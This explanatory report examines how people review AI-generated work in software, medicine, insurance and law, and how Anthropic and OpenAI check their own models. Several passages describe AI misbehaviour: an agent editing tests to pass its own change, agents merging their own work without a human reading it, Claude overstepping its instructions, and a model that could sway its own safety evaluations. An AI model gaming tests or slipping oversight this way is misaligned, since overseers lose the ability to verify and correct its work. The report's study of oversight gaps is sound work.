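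### Where the interviews and the survey disagree

The interviewees gave a gloomier account than the survey respondents. They complained of repeated mistakes, revisions that ignored their comments, and authors who did not respect their time. For each of these problems, more survey respondents reported a decrease than an increase. For repeated mistakes, 32% reported fewer and 24% reported more.

Interviewees said that AI-written pull request descriptions often left out the reason for a change, whereas most survey respondents thought descriptions had improved. Both may be right if more pull requests now come with a full description of what changed but no explanation of why.

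Newman and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different jobs. The interviewees were senior developers with heavy review loads, and some worked on older code, which AI systems handle less well. If so, the survey average hides a burden that falls mostly on a few people. The company that doubled its output shows a hint of the same pattern. A handful of its reviewers wrote so many comments that the researchers reported medians to keep them from distorting the results. A company could have a tolerable average workload and still depend on a few exhausted people for most of its careful review.

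### Reviewers who say they check harder

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, many of whom had reviewed code in open-source projects. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they too had more to review since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, and 60.7% said that low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers were at least a minor problem.

But of the 200 who described a change in how they worked, 62.5% said they now tested the code more actively and relied less on how it looked. One used to glance over new tests but now read them with "maximum scrutiny", because AI-written tests can miss the important cases while appearing to cover everything. Such scrutiny can be worthwhile. In Toub's closed pull request, for example, the agent had edited the tests to suit its own change.

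The survey also asked how willing people were to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic tests. They were less willing when an AI had written it, for all eight kinds of change in the survey. The gap was widest for changes meant to tidy the code without altering what it did, where 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written change and 19.7% an AI-written one. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. The researchers treat these gaps as upper limits, partly because the question about AI always came second.

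Many of these reviewers also set conditions for starting a review. Two thirds wanted the automated tests to pass first. About 65% would postpone or skip an AI-written change if its description was vague, and about half would do so if it was very large and not broken into parts. Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions to everyone's code.

Reviewers' willingness to help depended on how much effort they thought the author had put in. When a change seemed to come straight from a prompt, nearly half of those who discussed the question described a colder kind of review. One called such a change "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". Others resented doing the debugging that the author had skipped.

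This is hard to reconcile with the falling share of substantive reviews at the company that doubled its output. People may overstate their own diligence, or many of those in this survey may have had more freedom. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can usually leave a vague pull request unread or close it, which may be much harder for an employee whose colleagues are trying to double their output. A third possibility is that reviewers check AI-written changes more carefully when they do check them, but more changes get no careful check at all. The small rise in comments on AI-labelled changes at the company is consistent with this last explanation.

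### What practitioners argue in public

Agarwal and colleagues could not tell from GitHub records why review was changing, so they studied what programmers had written about it. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, then used AI models to filter them and label the arguments in a random sample of 3,100. They used those labels to build, largely by hand, a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links between them.

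Programmers most often wrote that a heavier review load leads people to skim and wears down their willingness to do the job well. Many added that AI-written code is hard to review because it looks professional, and one wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others read every line with suspicion, which caught more mistakes but took longer. So the same code could be approved with little scrutiny or reviewed unusually carefully, depending on the reviewer.

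Agarwal and colleagues describe people's opinions and present their account as a proposed theory that others should test. They warn that their sources include companies with products to promote, enthusiastic early adopters and possibly some AI-generated text. A claim that appears in hundreds of posts may have spread because it is true or because people repeat each other.

The most worrying claim is that shallow review makes later review worse. Programmers learn a codebase partly by reading other people's changes, so if they skim, they understand less of it and find the next change harder to judge. Newman and colleagues' survey gives this only weak support so far. In it, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a gap too small to show which view is more common.

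## What happens when busy people review AI output in medicine, insurance and law?

People in all three fields have signed computer-generated work that they had barely checked, but it is much less clear that they did so for lack of time. Doctors edit most of the clinical notes that AI drafts for them, though some change very little. At one American insurer, doctors rejected claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, because the company had built a system for doing so. Lawyers who cited nonexistent court cases have blamed an assistant more often than a deadline.

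### Replies to patients

Hospitals brought in AI partly to cope with a rise in messages from patients, whereas in software, AI systems themselves created much of the extra work for reviewers. Texas Medical Association's *Patient Portal Messages Spiked After 2020; AI May Help* reports an analysis of records from 2,067 American hospitals and 47,100 clinics. Between 2020 and 2025, messages from patients rose 153%, while office visits rose 17%.

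Some health systems use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor can edit and send, or ignore. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. Many felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measurements of the time saved were inconsistent. The low use is somewhat reassuring, since a doctor who ignores a draft isn't approving it blindly, but the high rate of editing is less reassuring because even deleting a greeting counts as an edit.

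AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, which may explain why they saved so little time. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors who corrected AI-written answers to patients' questions, one doctor complained of "a maze of information" and another said that a short answer becomes a long one. A doctor who would have written "no" has to check several paragraphs. One draft told patients to eat nothing for six hours before surgery. A doctor pointed out that cataract surgery usually needs only a local anaesthetic and two hours of fasting, but someone less familiar with the operation could easily have left the instruction in.

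Researchers at Dartmouth led an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics and found that AI drafts may add editing work in some cases, according to a summary posted by C4TBH. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one".

A pleasant tone can make mistakes harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small test in which 49 health professionals judged ten replies by doctors and ten by GPT-3.5, an early model. They rated the model's replies as more empathetic and easier to read, but their ratings for accuracy did not differ significantly. Today's models write better and probably make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have even less reason to suspect the mistakes that remain.

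None of these figures shows how many wrong statements doctors sent to patients. Researchers can count the errors that got through only if they already know where the errors were.

### Clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes this way in two months of 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

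They found that 18% of the drafts left out something that belonged in the note and 11.5% contained something that nobody had said. Most of the errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one that could have caused serious harm. One draft wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious.

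The software vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 notes. In the median note, physicians changed 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so leaving a note unchanged isn't necessarily careless. They seem to have edited far more notes than had errors, presumably to suit their own style.

Physicians also differed in how much they edited, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The first may have been skimming, or may have liked the way the AI wrote.

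Taylor and colleagues did not check the signed notes for errors, so the number of serious errors that physicians missed is unknown. The assessments also relied on physicians' memories of their own visits, typically about four hours later. The physicians were volunteers who knew that the hospital was testing the drafts for safety. The project team asked each of them to assess 20 drafts, but most assessed fewer, despite repeated reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

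Unchanged text was rarer in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026). Most clinicians (84.5%) edited moderately and left 5.5% of note sections unchanged. A smaller group (13.5%) edited much more heavily and left only 1.7% unchanged.

Accuracy is one of several reasons clinicians edit AI-drafted notes. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all of whom used an AI scribe frequently. Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, and 25 about billing, legal risk or the strength of the evidence. For example, a doctor might say "possibly" but the draft would give a definite diagnosis. Doctors corrected this partly because a firm diagnosis could be used against them if it proved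 wrong.

Fear of liability may therefore get doctors to read some passages closely, as the threat of inspection is supposed to do for auditors. The interviewees also caught obvious mistakes, such as a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. But they also complained about length, with one saying, "AI is long. We're pressed for time."

A companion paper, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), examined the changes themselves. Of 713 edits in 200 notes, 40% involved tests, procedures or lab orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 7.2% involved language style. (An edit could fall into more than one group.) These clinicians were clearly reading for medical content. But the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, which left out the notes most likely to have been reviewed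 less carefully.

### How long doctors spend on a draft

The best figures on editing time come from 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared notes that the same 164 clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe. Clinicians spent a median of 19.2 minutes editing a note with AI and 18.4 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither figure includes the time spent producing the first draft. The clinicians therefore spent about as long revising the AI's drafts as their own, which is evidence against the idea that they were signing without reading.

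The health system tracked whether clinicians finished their notes within 24 hours for patients admitted to hospital and within 72 hours for those sent home. Clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI met the 72-hour limit for 94.0% of their AI-assisted notes and 90.7% of the others. AI-assisted notes were also about half as likely to contain text copied from earlier records, a shortcut similar to the auditors' reuse of last year's papers.

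Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether the notes were accurate. As with merged code, the health system could see that the work was finished sooner but not whether it was right. Clinicians also chose when to use the scribe and used it for only 8.6% of all notes, so they may have reserved it for patients whose cases were easy to record.

Other measurements of editing time are rare and don't agree. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. It also cites evidence that human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% (presumably of notes) to 7.8%. Omissions, the most common error at Davis, may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to remember something that isn't on the page.

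Hospitals could use the time AI saves to let doctors check drafts more carefully or to book more patients. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that AI scribes at five American hospitals cut documentation by 16 minutes a day, about 10%, and that visits increased slightly. So far, the pressure from extra patients looks small.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-documented case in insurance involves software much simpler than a language model. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. More than a decade earlier, Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it would pay for with particular diagnoses. A system called PXDX flagged any claim that didn't match the list and sent it to one of the company's doctors to sign the denial.

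Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at the average speed would have taken about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor said they could "click and submit" 50 denials in ten seconds. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

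Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. But former Cigna doctors confirmed they had used the system to reject claims quickly, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed it, said no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

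The reviewers' lack of time was part of the design. Muney said that reviewing every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed nearly 80 doctors working full time for those two months to review the 300,000 claims.

Former executives said an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than reviewing it. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would let it turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. With savings that small, rejecting the claims made financial sense only if people spent almost no time on them.

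Before Cigna used PXDX for the nerve test, it paid every claim for the test without review. PXDX replaced automatic payment with automatic denial and added a doctor's signature, so for these claims it did not turn a careful reading into a hurried one. The software company that let some changes through with only automatic approval had also decided that people need not look at them, but it recorded that nobody had, whereas a Cigna patient received a letter signed by a doctor.

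One such patient was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, though he was unlikely to have one without an earlier test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overruled Cigna, and it paid.

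Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so it would learn about few of its mistakes. The mistakes also mostly went against the patient, because a doctor who signed without reviewing a claim was rejecting it. Hurried patent examiners, by contrast, erred towards approval. Lack of review favours the default outcome, which at Cigna saved the reviewer's employer money.

Whether PXDX broke the law is disputed. A former Cigna executive, who had thought the idea might fall into a legal grey area, said the company's lawyers had approved it. California's rules require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims, and Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would comply. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the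 state's requirements. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued in federal court in California over the lack of individual review. Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify coding.

The PXDX case shows that reviewers can sign off on thousands of decisions with almost no review, even when they are qualified doctors and many states expect them to examine the records. It isn't evidence about how well AI judges claims, because PXDX compares two codes and can't consider anything else about the patient. A modern AI system could read the whole file and might well make better decisions, though a doctor would need longer to check its reasoning than to check a match against a list.

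### Invented cases in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and quotations, and lawyers have cited them in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database listed 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

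The count roughly tripled in less than ten months. More lawyers may be using AI, and judges and opponents now know what to look for, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers became three times as careless. Charlotin notes that the database includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and leaves out the wider range of fake citations and AI use in court filings.

Many of the cases also involve no lawyer. Pfefferkorn analysed the American cases up to October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that 114 involved lawyers or their staff and 160 involved people representing themselves. If the proportions have stayed the same, about 600 of the 1,492 American cases involve lawyers.

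Of the 129 law firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample, half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn suggests AI tools must seem like a godsend to overworked lawyers at small firms. That is plausible, but small practices also dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up much of any such sample. They may also have nobody available to do a second reading.

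### What the lawyers blamed

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects explanations that lawyers gave to courts. Some blamed a lack of time. A lawyer in Indiana had a full schedule and three days to file a brief, so he asked a paralegal to write it and did not review the draft carefully. A lawyer in South Carolina admitted to "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". Lawyers in Michigan said they had lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline, with about 1,500 pages of exhibits to file, and had slipped up in their usual checks.

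Most often, however, the lawyers blamed their assistants. One said her husband's death had distracted her, and another blamed vertigo and malware. Several said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases. All of them were explaining themselves to a judge who might punish them, so they had a reason to blame a short deadline or an unreliable assistant even if they simply hadn't bothered to check.

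Mocadlo's experiment gives another reason to doubt that haste explains most of these cases. When time was short, the auditors tended to protect the objective task. Checking whether a case exists is about as objective as legal work gets, and the other side has a strong incentive to catch a mistake. A hurried lawyer who knew the risk would probably skimp on something else. It seems more likely that many of these lawyers didn't know they needed to check, or trusted that somebody else had.

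A lawyer in Louisiana tried to verify her citations with what turned out to be an AI-assisted version of Westlaw, a legal research service, but it missed the fake ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Those tools may have improved since then, but an automated check can lead people to believe they have verified something when they haven't.

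Courts have mostly not accepted lawyers' excuses. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, however they produced it. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

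Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two of them. The third had said he received the brief at the last minute, though he also took responsibility for its errors.

Judges have also complained that invented citations distract from the merits of cases, according to Bloomberg Government. When lawyers don't check their work, opponents and judges have to check it instead, much as an engineer using an AI agent can create hours of review for colleagues.

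### Why this evidence is weaker than the software records

| | Doctors with AI scribes | Cigna's doctors | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to review | A median of 169 notes each in two months at Davis | Over 300,000 denials in two months among all of them | Unknown |
| Time per item | A median of 19.2 minutes of editing in the emergency departments | An average of 1.2 seconds | Unknown |
| Targets | Finishing notes on time and meeting billing rules | Monthly scorecards of cases cleared | Court deadlines |
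| Errors that got through | Unknown, though 5.3% of the drafts assessed at Davis had a serious one | Unknown, because few patients appeal | Invented cases that a judge or opponent noticed |
| Did researchers vary the time? | No | No | No |

In all three fields, the person who signs is supposed to be responsible for the result, but someone else usually has to find any mistakes. That may be an opposing lawyer with a strong motive to look, or a patient who would rather pay a $350 bill than dispute it. The number of known errors therefore depends heavily on who is looking for them.

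Nobody has figures for medicine, insurance or law comparable to those from the software company that doubled its output, where researchers saw the share of changes with human review fall as the workload rose. The Cigna records cover only the claims that doctors denied over two months. Charlotin's database contains only filings that went wrong and came to a judge's attention, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings lawyers check properly, or whether busy lawyers check fewer.

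Of the three fields, medicine could be the first to measure how time pressure affects review, because hospital software can already store the AI's draft, the signed note and the time a doctor spent editing. Researchers could use these records to see whether the same doctor misses more errors on a busy day than on a quiet one. The hospital at Davis has started part of this work by investigating whether how much doctors edit the drafts is related to how they rate them.

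## How do AI companies review the work of their own systems?

Anthropic and OpenAI now leave much of the checking of AI work to AI systems. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads code changes, but a person still has to approve them. At least one OpenAI team merges changes that no person has reviewed. Testers at OpenAI have complained of having only days to check a new model, and Anthropic has said it fixed some of its safety tests in a hurry. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies or unnamed insiders, and outsiders have checked only small parts of it.

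### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

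Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. But if engineers review one another's changes, each of them now has roughly eight times as much code to read.

Anthropic was calling code review a bottleneck by March 2026, when it began selling an AI reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and that customers said many of their pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". The tool uses several AI agents to check a pull request for bugs, try to filter out false alarms and rank the remaining findings by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Anthropic runs the tool on nearly every pull request but leaves the approval to a person. According to Anthropic's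 *Code Review* documentation, the tool's findings don't block a change, so the person approving it can ignore them.

Before Anthropic adopted the code review tool, 16% of its pull requests got substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote those comments. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* takes the 16% to mean comments by human reviewers, which is plausible. The 54% probably includes the tool's own comments. During Anthropic's internal use, the tool found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. At those rates the tool could account for the whole 54%, so the increase doesn't show that people were reviewing more than before.

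If the 16% refers to people, it is lower than the 21% of changes that still drew human comments at the end of the study of the company that doubled its output. But Anthropic may define "substantive" more strictly.

The tool does seem to catch real mistakes. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, though Anthropic doesn't say how many they ignored. Anthropic also looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is a useful improvement, since those bugs had got past Anthropic's checks at the time, but about two thirds would still have got through. A test on old bugs also can't show whether people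 read less carefully once they know an AI has already checked the code.

The June essay says human review will become a bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude, but Anthropic had told its customers in March that it already was one. The tool may have relieved the pressure in the meantime. There is some reason to doubt this, because Newman and colleagues found that developers elsewhere who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. But their survey covered only one point in time, and the developers with the longest queues may have been the first to try AI review.

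One person could hardly check some of the work at Anthropic line by line. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic doesn't say how long the engineer spent reading the fixes. Reading them at ten minutes each, the time Toub spent on his .NET change, would have taken about 133 hours. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

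### An OpenAI team that made human review optional

In August 2025 a team at OpenAI started building a software product without writing any of the code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. Three engineers directed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. That rate rose as the team grew to seven.

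Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and keeps revising until they all approve. Human review of pull requests is optional, and agents often merge their own work. The team also requires few checks before a change is merged, on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code.

Reading all the code would have been a full-time job. A million lines across 1,500 pull requests averages about 670 lines per pull request, or more than 2,300 lines per engineer per day, not counting code that later changes replaced. Lopopolo told Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI-assisted programming, that the team came to trust the quality of the code "by necessity", when a third engineer joined and pull requests began arriving faster than the team could review them. The team seems to have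 run out of review time before it worked out how to trust the agents.

The team put some of the effort it saved into other checks. Automatic rules enforce the structure of the code, and agents can run the product and look at the results. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then gave that job to agents, and a person can review most of the resulting changes in under a minute.

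Lopopolo gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how well this works. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI, where a fault would mostly inconvenience colleagues. Lopopolo warns against assuming that other teams could do the same without a similar investment, and says the team doesn't yet know how such a codebase holds up over years. OpenAI hasn't said how many of its other teams have made human review optional, and one experimental team's practice is a poor guide to how the company reviews the code behind ChatGPT.

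### When agents ask for permission

A coding agent also needs checking while it works, because it can delete files or send data somewhere it shouldn't. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. These requests are much smaller than a pull request, and a user may see dozens or hundreds of them in a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the permission checks switched off. At some point, 62% of users have either switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything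 on a computer.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests they will say no when they are paying attention. But users may reject a safe plan because they dislike it, so the two rates measure different things.

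Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. These are the results, worked out from the published totals:

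| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone.

The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers looked at each request, so the result could reflect haste, boredom or a habit of clicking "yes". People who saw more than 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw only a few.

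The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they were working on someone else's code and could do no real damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use the automatic mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

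Anthropic gives two main reasons for automating the decision. Constant questions make people responsible for security while they are busy with something else, and they stop Claude from working alone for long periods. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It is also the default for Anthropic's own staff. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

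The classifier's first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter, which blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on Anthropic's internal traffic. A second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flags, and this cut that share to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this increase so that people would be interrupted less often.

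The 17% comes from a small sample of difficult cases, which may be why it is higher than the 11% in the experiment. When Anthropic published the figure, it said that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, have tested the automatic mode against attacks, but Anthropic itself made the comparison with human reviewers.

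### Days instead of months at OpenAI

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for these tests. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had "just days" for work that used to take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and testers found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. For o3, a newer and more capable model, some testers had less than a week. One called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

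The sources also said the tests had become less thorough, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, since extra training can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. The sources said it had done this only with older, less capable models. They added that some testing used "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that the company later changed. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

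OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be true. One week of automated runs can contain more testing than six months of waiting for results, and testers who have already examined GPT-4 know better where to look. But automation mainly speeds up tests that already exist. If some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took two months to find because nobody had thought to look for them, a week may be too short to find the next ones. OpenAI didn't say in its reply how many hours people spent testing o3, which would have helped settle the matter.

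The pace seems to have increased since then. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models much faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", and that the demands on safety kept increasing. The newsletter aidatumpoint quotes the memo in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

### Claude checks the tests of Claude

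AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing what it can do and how they tested it. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic said that its staff, working in a hurry, had used the model extensively to repair the software that tested it and to analyze the results. It saw a potential risk that an untrustworthy model could influence its own test results. Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but it warned that on short schedules "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

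Anthropic didn't say that this had already happened, or how much of the model's work on the tests a person had read. The reassurance is also slightly circular, because some of the evidence for the model's safety came from tests it had helped repair.

A harsher outside commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, complained that Anthropic was releasing models only a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days to test them, and that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

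Anthropic relied more on its staff's opinions where the automatic tests had become too easy. When it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher, the model had roughly reached the scores below which this was supposed to be ruled out. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could replace such a researcher.

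METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, later reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published the same month. Anthropic gave METR confidential material, including an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* advised Anthropic to survey more people and word the questions better. This was an outside check, but it covered the risk from automated research, so it doesn't show how carefully Anthropic's staff had read Claude's changes to the tests.

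Later system cards don't give time pressure its own heading, and none appears in the table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. The card does report that Anthropic was worried enough about what the model might do to its internal systems that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to review the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. A day is not long, but this is one of the few times that an AI company has said how long a check took.

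Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has no such section in its table of contents either. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though it reports that METR's findings agreed with its view that the risk from automated AI research was low. In one section of the card, Claude reviews the company's assessment of whether the model behaves as intended.

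Claude had done a similar review of Anthropic's risk report in August. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code for that review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company called Claude's criticisms fair and said more time would have helped, but published the report. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August report and did not.

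### What the companies leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how much their AI systems produce, but very little about the people who check it. Neither company gives figures for:

- the hours that its engineers spend on review each week, or the number of changes each of them reviews
- the time a person spends on an AI-written change before approving it
- the share of changes across the company that a person approves without comment, or that no person reviews at all
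- how often changes that only an AI has reviewed go wrong, compared with similar changes that a person has read
- the hours of human work that go into testing a model before release, and how much of the AI's own work on those tests anybody rereads.

Some of these figures would be fairly easy to collect. Newman and colleagues estimated weekly review hours by emailing a survey, and Meta has disclosed how many changes its RADAR system merged without a person. The time reviewers spend reading is harder to measure, because an open browser tab doesn't prove that anyone is looking at it.

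Companies may also want to keep such figures private, since a competitor could learn from them how fast they work. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shared more sensitive things with outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risks of using AI agents inside the companies.

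## Is thinner review caused by workload, habit or earned trust?

All three probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does. The best study of individual code reviewers suggests habit is a cause, but its figures would look much the same if AI-written code had improved. Lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in three experiments a time limit did not reliably make people accept wrong AI advice more often.

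Suppose a reviewer who used to spend half an hour on each AI-written change now spends ten minutes. The reviewer may have three times as many changes to read (workload). Or nothing bad happened after the last hundred approvals, and the reviewer has slipped into approving without much thought (habit). Or the AI makes fewer mistakes than it used to, and ten minutes is now enough (earned trust). These explanations make different predictions about the reviewer's diligence:

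| | If the queue shrinks | If approvals pile up but time is ample | If the AI's error rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | It recovers | It holds steady | It falls only if the queue grows |
| Habit | It stays low | It falls | It falls anyway |
| Earned trust | It doesn't change | It falls only as far as the AI's work has improved | It holds steady |
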